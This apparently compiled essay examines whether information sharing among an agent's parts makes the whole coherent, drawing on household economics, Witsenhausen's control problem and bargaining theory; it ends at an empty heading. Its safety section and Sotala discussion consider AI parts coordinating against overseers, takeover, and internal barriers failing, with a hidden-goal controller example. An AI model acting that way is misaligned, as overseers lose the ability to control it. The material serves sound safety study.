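# Information sharing among the parts of an agent and whether it makes the whole coherent

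## What a many-part agent is and how information could unify it

A composite agent is a system of several parts whose joint behaviour an observer can usefully describe as that of one agent. Each part has its own information and may have its own goals. Firms, states and animal bodies fit this description to varying degrees, and some researchers extend it to the human mind and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A component counts as a part, or subagent, only if it selects actions toward some goal, as a firm's sales department does and its filing cabinets do not. Composite agents vary widely in how coherent they are, and one explanation is that their parts differ in how much information they share. Parts that share memory, talk openly or read from a common state can cooperate more easily, which should push the whole toward one consistent set of goals.

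### A household and its harvest

Economists have commonly treated the household as a single decision-maker, so it is a useful case for seeing how far a composite agent can fall short of being one. In the villages of Burkina Faso in the early 1980s, husbands and wives farmed separate plots, and each decided what to plant and how much labour and fertiliser to use. *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry 1995) used a survey of 150 such households to test whether these separate decisions made good use of the family's resources. The test relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra hour of weeding on a plot adds less to the harvest than the hour before. A household that wants the largest harvest will therefore work two plots equally hard if they are alike and carry the same crop in the same year.

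In the households Udry studied, yields on women's plots were about 30 percent lower than on similar plots that men controlled, and the men's plots received more labour and fertiliser per acre. Udry estimated that the average household could have grown about 6 percent more of the crops in question by redistributing the same labour and fertiliser between the spouses' plots. The gap persisted on plots within 100 metres of the house, so walking distance does not explain it, and he found no significant difference between men's and women's techniques. He could not fully exclude hidden differences in the soil, but the land quality he could observe made them an unlikely explanation.

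Nobody in these families wanted a smaller harvest, and with 6 percent more grain to divide, husband and wife could both have had more. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off, so this harvest was inefficient. A whole that ends up with an inefficient outcome loses something all its parts want.

### What coherence means

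Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes and one set of beliefs, rather than working against each other. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Kaj Sotala, who writes about the mind as a collection of subagents, gives a rougher test. A coherent agent switches to a better strategy for its goals when it learns of one. The ideal case is the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. According to *Why Subagents?*, the theorems behind this ideal show that a system whose behaviour doesn't maximise some utility function wastes resources or lets others exploit it.

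A household can be exploited when its members want different things. Suppose the wife would pay a small fee to swap the family's bicycle for a goat, and the husband would pay to swap the goat back. A trader who visits when only one of them is at home can collect these fees repeatedly, leaving the family with the same bicycle and less money.

Waste and incoherence are related, but a household can be incoherent without wasting anything. Udry models an efficient household as maximising U_F + λU_M, the wife's utility plus the husband's multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is fixed, the household has one ranking of outcomes and looks like a single agent. If λ changes with each spouse's income, the household may waste nothing on any given day and still rank outcomes differently from month to month. Real families may be like this. Udry cites work on Canadian data that ruled out a household with one fixed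 ranking but could not rule out an efficient one.

### From shared information to a single goal

Information integration means pooling what the parts know, through shared memory, communication or common state. It is different from integrated information, which is a measure of consciousness. The argument that pooling makes the whole coherent is as follows. Each part sees more of what the others have, do and want, so it can catch a part that breaks an agreement and check a promise before relying on it. The parts can therefore make bargains that would otherwise be too risky, such as an afternoon's work on a spouse's field in return for a share of the crop. Once they have made every bargain that benefits them all, the whole behaves as if it had a single goal, which is some weighted mixture of theirs.

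Udry's households fit this argument poorly. Detection deters cheating only if the parts expect to keep dealing with one another and can punish a breach. Under those conditions, game theory's folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain an efficient outcome. Spouses have a long relationship and presumably see much of each other's work, yet their fields still lost 6 percent. Udry suggests that imperfect information makes it harder for husband and wife to trade labour. He also suggests that a woman who kept renting her land to her husband might lose her claim to it, a problem that openness would not fix. He found that whole villages lost about 13 percent through misallocation between households, so people who live together waste less than neighbours do. But they also share a granary and children, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of information.

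An experiment can vary what spouses know without changing the marriage itself. Ashraf (2009), in *Spousal Control and Intra-Household Decision Making*, brought 146 married couples to a bank in the Philippines, gave each spouse about a day's wage, and randomly assigned the couples to one of three conditions. In the first, spouses decided in separate rooms, and as much as possible was kept from the other spouse. In the second, spouses learned together what each would receive and could choose, then decided without talking, knowing that all choices would be revealed afterwards. In the third, spouses had to discuss each choice before making it and saw each other's decisions immediately.

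Men who decided in private tended to put the money into their own accounts, while those who knew their wives would find out tended to commit it to spending on themselves, which is harder to undo. After discussion, more men put the money into their wives' accounts. The effect was strongest among men whose wives controlled the household's savings, and women whose husbands controlled the savings behaved the same way.

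Greater visibility alone did not produce cooperation here, but led people to spend money they would otherwise have hidden. The change came when the couples talked, but that condition also made decisions visible immediately, so the change cannot be attributed to talking alone. A deposit in the wife's account also doesn't prove that both spouses were better off, since it may only show that she got her way. A whole can become consistent because its parts have struck a bargain or because one part has won, and the two can look much alike from outside.

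### Coordination, cooperation and what a part can hide

Information might solve either of two problems. Parts with the same goal face a coordination problem. For example, two parents who want their child fetched from school each need to know whether the other is going. A message settles this, and neither has a reason to lie. Parts with different goals face a cooperation problem. Udry's farmers cared more about the output of their own plots, so a wife's report on how much help her field needed was also a bid for help. Such messages are often cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them. More bandwidth helps the parents a great deal but may do little for the farmers unless something makes their reports credible.

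The type of private information also matters. Private information is something one part knows and another cannot check. It may be a fact, such as a bonus at work, which a payslip can prove, or an action, such as how carefully someone weeded a distant field. Private monitoring means that each part has only its own noisy evidence of what the others did and cannot see their evidence. Private information can also concern values, which are usually the hardest to establish because a part can misstate what it wants and the others can only infer the truth from its choices. Ashraf's conditions involved all three types, since privacy hid the income and the decisions, and the spouses stated their wishes in discussion. She argues that a husband who goes against a wish his wife has just stated can no longer claim that he misunderstood, so he expects a harsher response.

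Some plans require people to know what others know. Suppose a husband and wife each hear separately that the market has moved to Thursday. The wife, unsure whether her husband has heard, may still go on Wednesday so as not to leave him waiting. An announcement at supper makes the date common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Large groups find this hard to achieve for anything complicated. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, an unsigned set of working notes, conjectures that collectives of more than about a thousand people have too little bandwidth to establish common knowledge of complex values, so they fall back on the simplest aim they can all expect each other to share, which is to keep the collective going. The evidence is a handful of historical examples. If the conjecture is right, poor communication can leave a group coherent around a cruder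 goal, which the four-step argument does not anticipate.

Internal opacity means that an agent's parts cannot see one another's information, actions or goals. It can occur without opacity to human observers, and vice versa. In Ashraf's private condition, the researcher knew every choice, while the spouses knew only their own. A long-married couple at a dinner party may understand each other perfectly well while the guests cannot read either of them. An AI system like that couple would have well-coordinated parts, but its overseers could not follow the coordination.

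The parts of an agent can share all their information and still conflict. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes a woman named Maud as a team of selves with separate interests. (Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement.) At bedtime she sets her alarm for six, but in the morning she hits snooze again and again. Morning Maud shares Bedtime Maud's memory, so she knows what Bedtime Maud wanted, but she still stays in bed.

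### Whether optimisation makes the parts cohere

In a 2023 post, Sotala responded to a claim from a Facebook conversation that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, will have too much internal conflict to pursue a unified goal, so people should worry less about a single AI taking over the world for one fixed purpose. Sotala agreed that the conflict is real but did not find it very reassuring, because people and organisations still act largely as if they had unified goals. He argued that much human inconsistency is useful because it lets people suppress beliefs or traits where others would punish them and express them elsewhere, and that an AI that developers optimise for one goal may never face that pressure. He expected the first superintelligent AI to be too divided to carry out something as complex as a takeover, but he also expected AI to become far more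 unified than people can be, so that after enough attempts by different developers one system would succeed.

One commenter suggested that subagents may "cohere" under sufficient optimisation or training, with the one whose goals are most stable winning out. A reply argued that training might remove outright contradictions between the parts but probably wouldn't remove the parts themselves, because specialised subsystems are more efficient than one general one and physical limits restrict how much information can reach a central point at once. One hypothesis is that separate memory networks in the human brain take turns using a narrow channel to the neurons that weigh evidence, which would partly explain why novel decisions take time. Another commenter proposed internal prediction markets, where parts bet on what will happen or which action is best. A part could then profit by spotting an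 inconsistency elsewhere in the system, and prices would carry information that no part had to transmit in full.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes an older arrangement of this kind. On one model of the basal ganglia, a brain region involved in choosing actions, different subsystems submit bids for or against a movement, and the winning bid suppresses its rivals. The body can get up and run without the hunger system having any information about the threat system. The essay also quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who suggested that evolution might have removed direct connections between the mind's agencies because people would wear out their bodies if the agency for work could switch off the one for sleep. "Directness is too dangerous," he wrote. Minsky was concerned more with control than with knowledge, but his argument is a reason not to assume that a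 well-made mind gives every part access to every other.

The participants also disagreed about which parts count as agents. One saw a person using a protein-folding program as a single agent with a tool, and thought a future AI might likewise have one planner that holds all the goals and modules that hold none. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports second-hand that Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, has suggested a stricter test, under which a part is a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. Many specialised modules would fail that test, so there would be no need to bargain with them.

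In 2025 Ngo sketched a theory he calls coalitional agency, in which agents consist of competing and cooperating subagents, which are themselves made of smaller subagents. He criticises the last of the four steps, where the bargain yields one weighted goal. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they merge into one expected-utility maximiser with a weighted average of their utilities. The merged agent either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to how it is divided, in which case the smallest inducement can sway it. It has no way to value fairness between them. Both also have a reason to lie while the weights are being negotiated, since the only way to learn someone's utilities is to ask. Ngo would instead have the parts agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest, as when one person cuts the cake and the other chooses.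 For a whole mind he proposes prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for control over actions and votes for values.

Critics answered that two merging AIs would want an efficient result, and that a merge is efficient exactly when it produces an expected-utility maximiser, sometimes with a coin toss to decide which one. Ngo replied that this works only for idealised bargainers, because it rewards deception beforehand and defection by whichever side later finds it will get no cake. One critic who rejected the cake example was more sympathetic to objections based on imperfect information. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well the parts can verify one another. Good verification would weaken Ngo's case for elaborate procedures, but without it a single merged goal is hard to reach. Contracts among subagents face the same difficulty.

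Some conflicts survive even perfect pooling. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each part i as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes, which stands both for what the part expects and for what it favours. The part's utility for an outcome o is log P_i(o). To form the composite, they multiply the distributions together, each raised to a weight β_i, and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

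P(o) = (1/Z) · ∏ P_i(o)^β_i

A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own P_i. With only two possible outcomes, two parts with different probabilities cannot both gain, because the pooled probability falls between theirs. If one part gives outcome A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8, an equal-weight pool gives it about 0.71. Both parts favour A, so the first gains because the pool makes A more likely than it did, and the second loses because the pool makes A less likely.

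With three outcomes, pooling can benefit both parts. Suppose both give the same outcome a probability of 0.95, and one gives the other two outcomes 0.04 and 0.01 while the other gives them 0.01 and 0.04. Pooling raises the probability of the favourite to about 0.96, and both parts benefit. But Lee and colleagues prove that for some collections of parts, no choice of positive weights benefits every part. No part in the model conceals anything, so better communication would not help these parts. The result assumes that a part's values are the logarithm of its own forecasts, which Lee and colleagues take from the objective used to train language models.

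### The safety question

An AI system may find it hard to act as one against the people who run it if its parts have no access to one another's information, actions or goals. Developers could try to make the system safer by keeping these barriers in place. The opposing view is that capable systems will come to act as one anyway, because training removes barriers that reduce performance or because the parts find ways around them. Barriers strong enough to stop a system from carrying out a harmful plan may also stop it from doing its work.

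In most real systems, information, goals and power change together, so it takes different cases to study their effects separately. Two controllers with the same goal but no shared memory have no conflict of interest, so anything they lose by not sharing information comes from poor coordination alone. A committee whose members bargain while concealing their values adds a conflict of interest. Cartels that exchange sales figures can show whether seeing one another's actions keeps rivals to an agreement that each could profit by breaking. Cells joined by gap junctions, small channels that let signals pass directly from one cell to the next, can show whether sharing changes what a part pursues as well as what it knows. Patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres show what happens when a unified whole loses its main internal channel.

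In a team of language-model agents, the experimenter can decide exactly what each agent reads, which is impossible with a married couple. Evolved networks and language models of increasing capability are relevant to whether internal barriers last as systems improve. Proposals to keep an AI system's parts separate raise the engineering questions of how much pressure the barriers would have to withstand and who would notice if they failed.

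## Two controllers with one goal and no shared memory

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem in which two controllers have the same goal but perform much worse than they would if the second had a record of what the first observed. The problem belongs to team decision theory, which studies decision-makers who share a goal but have different information.

The first controller observes a number x0, which varies around zero on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. It may shift the number by any amount u1, at a cost of 0.04 times the square of the shift. The second controller observes the result, x1 = x0 + u1, blurred by random noise with a variance of 1. It then subtracts an amount u2, which costs nothing, and the square of whatever remains adds to the bill. Both controllers aim to minimise the average of

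0.04·u1² + (x1 − u2)²

The first controller therefore has exact knowledge but pays to act, while the second acts for free on blurred evidence.

If the second controller also receives x0, the cost is zero, because the first can leave the number unchanged and the second can subtract exactly x0, regardless of the noise. In *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, Zhu and Başar (2026) prove that the same holds for a chain of any length if each controller receives everything its predecessors observed and only the shifts and the final remainder carry a cost.

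### The best linear rules

When a single controller remembers everything, and the system has linear dynamics, bell-curve noise and squared costs, the best rule is linear. A linear rule multiplies whatever the controller observes by a fixed number. Witsenhausen's problem is the counterexample to control theorists' conjecture that linear rules would also be best for several controllers with separate information.

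Suppose first that the first controller does nothing. The second does best by multiplying its observation by 25/26, and the average squared remainder is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If the first controller instead cancels the number completely, it pays 0.04 × 25 = 1 on average, which is slightly worse. Between these extremes, it can scale the number down to t·x0, for an average total of

(1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1)

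The first term is the cost of shifting and the second is the error left by the second controller. The minimum is exactly 0.96, reached when t is about 0.958 or 0.042. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list 0.961852 for the best linear rule, but that figure must be slightly off, since doing nothing has a lower cost.

So under linear rules, the first controller's exact knowledge of x0 saves less than 0.2 percent. Scaling the number down leaves less to remove but makes the number harder to distinguish from the noise.

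### Turning the first action into a signal

Witsenhausen instead had the first controller move every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The second controller then only has to tell 5 from −5, and noise of this size almost never makes it confuse the two. The average cost falls to 0.404, nearly all of it from shifting the numbers. Using 4 and −4 instead lowers the cost to about 0.365.

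Suppose x0 is 5.5 and the noise is 0.9. If the first controller does nothing, the second observes 6.4, subtracts about 6.15 and overshoots by 0.65, which adds 0.43 to the cost. Under the rule with levels at 4 and −4, the first controller moves the number to 4, which adds 0.09 to the cost. The second observes 4.9, infers that the true value is 4 and subtracts exactly 4.

Under the same rule, the first controller moves a 3 up to 4, incurring a penalty to push the number away from zero even though the shared goal is to bring it to zero. The shift gives the second controller information it has no other way of getting. To an observer who took the pair for one agent with a memory, the parts would seem to be working against each other. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe this as a signalling incentive, meaning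 that a controller chooses its action partly to inform its teammate.

With more levels, the shifts are shorter, but the levels are closer together and easier to confuse. One good compromise, from *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020), has seven levels, at 0, ±6.15, ±12.8 and ±19.8, and a cost of 0.1712. The second controller mistakes one level for the next only when the noise exceeds about 3, which happens about twice in a thousand tries, but each mistake has a cost of about 40. Kron and colleagues compiled the following costs for the rules with several levels from earlier results and their own.

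| Rule | Shifting | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (t ≈ 0.958) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Two levels, at ±5 | 0.404 | 0.000 | 0.404 |
| Two levels, at about ±4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Four levels | 0.139 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| Eight slightly sloped steps | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |
| Second controller remembers x0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

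Each step in the eight-step rule slopes slightly, so x1 rises a little with x0 within the step. This saves some shifting and adds little ambiguity. Kron and colleagues assumed nothing about the shape of the rule in advance, and their search still produced a staircase, with a cost of 0.16692462. Mehmetoglu and colleagues found a ten-step rule with a cost of 0.16692291, so the extra steps make almost no difference. *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019) reports that an algorithm from 2017 achieved the lowest known cost. Nobody has proved how much lower the cost could go, but over decades of searching, the best results have settled at about 0.167.

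Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being best. They say a linear rule is optimal, however heavily shifts are penalized, if the standard deviation of x0 is at most half that of the noise. For a standard deviation of 5, their formula implies that linear rules are best only if the penalty for a shift is at least about 3.9 times its square, nearly a hundred times Witsenhausen's penalty. *Numerical Evaluation* puts a penalty of 1 times the square in the linear region, so the two papers disagree. In a numerical test, Lu and Li found a better nonlinear rule at only 39 of the 106 settings where their theorem predicts one, and at none of the 86 where it doesn't. They point out that a search can miss gains that arise only for very rare values of x0. They also used AI tools to expand the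 derivations, so the proof should be checked independently. If the proof is right, the exact optimum for Witsenhausen's numbers has no simple formula, because the ratio of x1 to x0 never approaches a fixed value as x0 grows.

Without shared memory, the pair loses 0.96 if it is limited to linear rules and about 0.167 if it can signal. Lu and Li cite work by Mitter and Sahai showing that, with other suitably chosen parameters, staircase rules beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor. Parts without shared memory or messages can therefore still communicate if one of them can observe the results of another's actions.

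### What the controllers must already share

The second controller can decode the signal only if it has the code. In Witsenhausen's problem, a designer chooses both rules together, so the controllers share a plan even though the second one doesn't observe x0.

Two pairs of linear rules tie for best, each with an average cost of 0.96. In one pair, the first controller does almost nothing and the second removes the number. In the other, the first controller removes about 96 percent of the number and the second makes a small correction. But if each controller leaves the work to the other, the average cost rises to about 21, and if both try to do it, the cost is about 1.84. Two parts with the same goal can therefore do far worse than either of two equally good plans allows if they follow different plans.

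A pair can also get stuck with a poor plan. If either controller uses a linear rule, the other does best with a linear rule too. Neither can therefore improve on 0.96 by changing its own rule alone, although changing both together would lower that figure by more than four fifths. Kron and colleagues' method improves one rule at a time, so it could have stopped at a poor solution. They started with a high penalty for shifting and lowered it in stages, re-optimising the pair each time, and steps appeared once the penalty was low enough.

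With three controllers in a row, the middle one has to read a signal and send a new one with the same action. Zhu and Başar studied this case with linear signalling and found three ways to divide the work. The first controller can cancel the number, the first two can leave nearly everything to the last, or the first two can share the effort. Sharing gives a penalty of about 0.90, against 0.96 for leaving both idle. Sharing was the best of the three only when the variance of x0 lay between about 21.9 and 28.2, and at either edge the best plan changed abruptly. These are numerical findings rather than proofs, but they suggest that a small change in conditions can require every part to switch plans at once.

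Some teams can avoid these difficulties without sharing everything. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that linear rules are optimal in problems of this kind if information is partially nested, meaning that whenever one controller's action affects what another observes, the second also knows what the first knew. Controllers that don't affect each other's observations need not share what they know. Bansal and Başar showed that linear rules remain optimal even without nested information if the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. The cost would have no such product if the second controller had to estimate the original x0 instead of cancelling the shifted number.

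### How hard it is to plan for separate agents

Finding the best rules for Witsenhausen's two controllers is hard even though each acts only once. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a version of the problem with whole-number values is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

Planning becomes harder still when agents act repeatedly. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that work for a common reward but make their own observations of a world that changes partly at random. A plan must specify what each agent does after every sequence of observations it might receive. With two possible observations per step, an agent that acts ten times has 1,023 such sequences, and each further step roughly doubles the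 number.

For two agents and a limited number of steps, finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP. For problems in this class, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, so a small increase in the problem's size can multiply the work. No NEXP-complete problem can be solved in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. This has been proven, whereas the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems is a conjecture.

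A single agent can reduce its history to a set of probabilities for the current state of the world, and then plan backwards from the last step. Two agents with separate observations can't do this independently, because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. A planner therefore has to choose both complete plans together.

This obstacle disappears if agents can share all their observations at every step without penalty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that the team's problem then reduces to that of a single agent, because every member has the same history and can work out the same joint action. If the pooled observations reveal the full state of the world, this problem can be solved in a reasonable time. If they leave the state uncertain, it can still be very hard, though researchers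 believe it is easier than the two-agent problem.

This is the clearest support so far for the idea that pooling information makes many parts into one agent. But a complexity class describes the worst cases, and particular teams may have much easier problems. In Witsenhausen's example, researchers found rules that bring the quantity being minimized down to about 0.167, but they couldn't prove what the optimum is.

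### When sharing is imperfect or goals differ

The result on free communication assumes that sharing is also complete and noiseless. Suppose Witsenhausen's second controller remembers x0 only roughly, with an error variance of 1, the same as in its other observation. If the first controller does nothing, the second can average the memory and the observation, and the cost is about 0.49. That is about half the cost of doing nothing without memory, but nearly three times the cost of the staircase, which also uses no memory. Memory alone beats signalling alone only if the memory's error variance is below about 0.2.

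A team could use both. Extra information can't make its best plan worse, but it can make that plan harder to find. Mehmetoglu and colleagues note that when the controllers have side information related to x0, the search runs into many solutions that are not the best but that no small change improves. Communication may also use resources, as it does when language-model agents must process every message they receive. In Witsenhausen's problem, a perfect record of x0 is worth at most about 0.167 per round to a pair that already signals well, and up to 0.96 to a pair restricted to linear rules.

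The zero-cost solution also depends on the common goal. The second controller can work out x1 from x0 only because it knows what the first controller did. Suppose the first secretly prefers a final value of 1. It can shift the number up by 1 for a cost of 0.04, and if the second then subtracts x0 as planned, the final value is 1. The second controller's observation contains evidence of the shift, but the noise is as large as the shift, so a single round would hardly reveal it. Perfect memory of the original number would not help, because the missing information is now about the first controller's goal.

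## A committee of subagents that bargains with private information

Parts that cannot see one another's goals can still protect themselves if each has a veto. *Why Subagents?*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a committee that holds a pizza and swaps it for another only if no member objects. A trader could collect fees from the household with the bicycle and the goat because either spouse could swap alone. He can't do that to this committee, because no member agrees to end up worse off. Wentworth also shows that if a pattern of preferences over a finite set of outcomes never runs in a circle, some committee with vetoes can reproduce it.

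The committee still may not behave like one agent with one utility function. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell use their own tastes as an example.

| Utility to | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since both gain. But they will never swap anchovy for either of the other toppings, or the reverse, because one of them always objects. These refusals can't mean that the pair values the toppings equally, because then mushroom and pepperoni would both equal anchovy, and the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. So no single set of numbers assigned to the toppings can represent the pair's preferences, which economists call incomplete.

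Financial markets are Wentworth's larger example. Traders accept only deals that benefit them, so outsiders can't easily exploit the market as a whole. But what the market buys depends on which traders have become rich, and the traders never vote to redistribute their wealth. So two markets with the same traders and the same prices can make different choices if their histories differ.

### A contract that makes the committee act as one

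Wentworth later concluded that the pizza committee does waste something. Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They accept any first offer, because both like cheese least. After that, their vetoes block every swap except from mushroom to pepperoni. They end up with mushroom 2 times in 9, pepperoni 4 times and anchovy 3 times, and each has an average utility of 19/9, or about 2.11.

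Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract. John promises not to block a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block one from anchovy to pepperoni. Each swap comes up once in 9 tries, so they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom only once in 9 tries and pepperoni 5 times. Each man's average rises to 20/9, or about 2.22. The pair also has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

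The same contract can be a bad deal for one side if the odds change. Suppose the second offer is pepperoni three times in five, and mushroom and anchovy one time in five each. David would now give up anchovy for pepperoni three times as often as he gained anchovy in place of mushroom, and his average would fall by 1/15. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When the two men sign, a random draw puts David's promise into effect with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays the same, and each man's average rises by 1/15.

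Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a committee prefers one outcome to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. A committee whose members keep signing such contracts will become a single utility maximiser unless their bargaining breaks down. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members agree on the odds of each offer. They also assume that members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade, which they admit is odd. They suggest that the foresight might instead come from a designer, evolution or a training process.

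### Avoiding waste without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already argued, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that an agent can avoid waste and keep its preferences incomplete. He points out that the theorems usually cited for the opposite view do not establish it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which is completeness. Waste does not appear in the theorem.

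Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. That person isn't indifferent, because if they valued the two equally, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. They could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that an agent never settle for anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the person keeps the album. He shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

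In a discussion of the contracts argument, Thornley extended the rule to whole sequences of trades. If John and David hold mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, they can plan to make both swaps. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers will come. Thornley replied that an agent can compare plans by the probabilities they give to each outcome. In the example with two random offers, the pair would then reject a plan to always use their vetoes, because both men prefer the odds under the contract.

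In that case, Thornley's plan and Wentworth's contract lead to the same behaviour. They differ when a complete ranking would gain the agent nothing. Thornley's agent might swap A for B, then B for A, and then turn down a slightly improved B, which no agent with a complete ranking would do. He hopes to use such gaps in an agent's ranking to build AI agents that will not give anything up to influence whether people shut them down. But he concedes that an agent with these gaps may have no reason to preserve them.

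Thornley seems to be right that avoiding waste doesn't require a single utility function. But his rule offers little help to a committee whose members hide what they want, because somebody has to know both men's utilities to draw up a fair contract or to see that one plan is better for both.

### What it costs to keep the parts honest

A commenter on the contracts argument raised this difficulty and pointed to a theorem about a buyer and a seller. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one person who owns an object and another who may value it more. The object could also be control over an agent's behaviour. Suppose one part of the agent, the holder, has control for the next hour, and another part, the requester, wants that hour. Each knows what the hour is worth to itself, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything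 between 0 and 1. The parts can pay each other in some currency, such as credits toward later hours.

If the subagents could see each other's values, the hour would go to the requester whenever the requester valued it more. That happens half the time, and the average difference in value is then 1/3, so the expected gain is 1/6.

When the values are private, the parts need a procedure that gives them no reason to lie. Suppose a procedure always gives the hour to the part that values it more. A requester with value v then gets it with probability v, the chance that the holder's value is lower. If this requester claimed a slightly lower value, it would pay what a requester with that value pays, but it would value the hour slightly more than that requester does. To keep it honest, the procedure must let its expected gain rise with v at a rate of v. Starting from zero, the gain adds up to v²/2,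 which averages 1/6 across all requesters. By the same reasoning, the holder must also gain 1/6 on average. Together they must gain 1/3, but the exchange creates only 1/6, so someone outside would have to supply the rest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove a general result. If each side's possible values form a range with no gaps and the two ranges overlap, no procedure that both sides are willing to take part in can always reach the efficient outcome without a subsidy.

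The best the parts can do in this example is a simple auction that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Both name a price at the same moment, and if the requester's price is at least as high as the holder's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the holder asks for two thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the requester offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. Suppose the hour is worth 0.4 to the holder and 0.6 to the requester. The holder asks for about 0.52 and the requester offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and they miss a gain of 0.2. If the hour were worth 0.8 to the requester, it would offer about 0.62 and they would trade at about 0.57.

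Under these strategies, they trade only when the requester's value is at least 1/4 higher than the other's. The expected gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of what it would be with full information. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile trades, but each of those would have gained less than 1/4.

| Arrangement | Smallest difference in value that leads to a trade | Chance of a trade | Expected total gain |
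|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's value | any | 1/2 | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Best bargaining with private values | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 (0.141) |
| A broker that maximises its own profit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 (0.083) |

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if a contract would benefit everyone, a third party could earn a fee by arranging it. But a broker that controls the only channel between the parts earns the most by blocking all but the most valuable trades. In this example, it halves the total gain and keeps half of what is left. A central module that served its own interests could do the same to the rest of an agent.

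More talk between the parts would not raise the 84 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite rely on the revelation principle, which says that any equilibrium of any bargaining game is equivalent to a procedure in which both sides report their values and have no reason to lie. This includes games with long rounds of cheap talk before the offers. More communication alone therefore doesn't bring the parts closer to acting as one, but a way to check each other's values could.

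### Where the theorem applies

The figure of 84 percent assumes that both sides reason their way to an equilibrium. Experiments show that people facing an unfamiliar game seldom do, according to Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015). In his model of the auction, traders bargain too hard if they assume that their partner names prices at random, and the total gain is then well below the equilibrium level. If they instead expect their partner to make that assumption, they are too accommodating, and they gain more than equilibrium traders would. Less rational parts may therefore cooperate worse or better than parts that reason their way to an equilibrium.

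The theorem also fails when values can take only a few levels. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, and nobody has a reason to lie. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of work showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a mind with thousands of competing parts might lose little efficiency. But parts of a real agent probably bargain over many things at once, and Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done little work on such negotiations when money also changes hands.

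The condition most likely to fail inside an agent is that each part can leave. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found procedures that encourage honest reports, produce efficient outcomes and need no subsidy, but under which some participants expect to lose. Suppose the holder and the requester adopt such a procedure before either knows what the hour will be worth to it, and split the expected gain equally. Each then expects to gain 1/12. But a requester that later finds its value is below about 0.41 expects to lose by taking part, and would leave if it could. Parts that commit before learning their values and cannot leave may therefore reach the efficient outcome without seeing each other's values.

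### Showing private information on conditions

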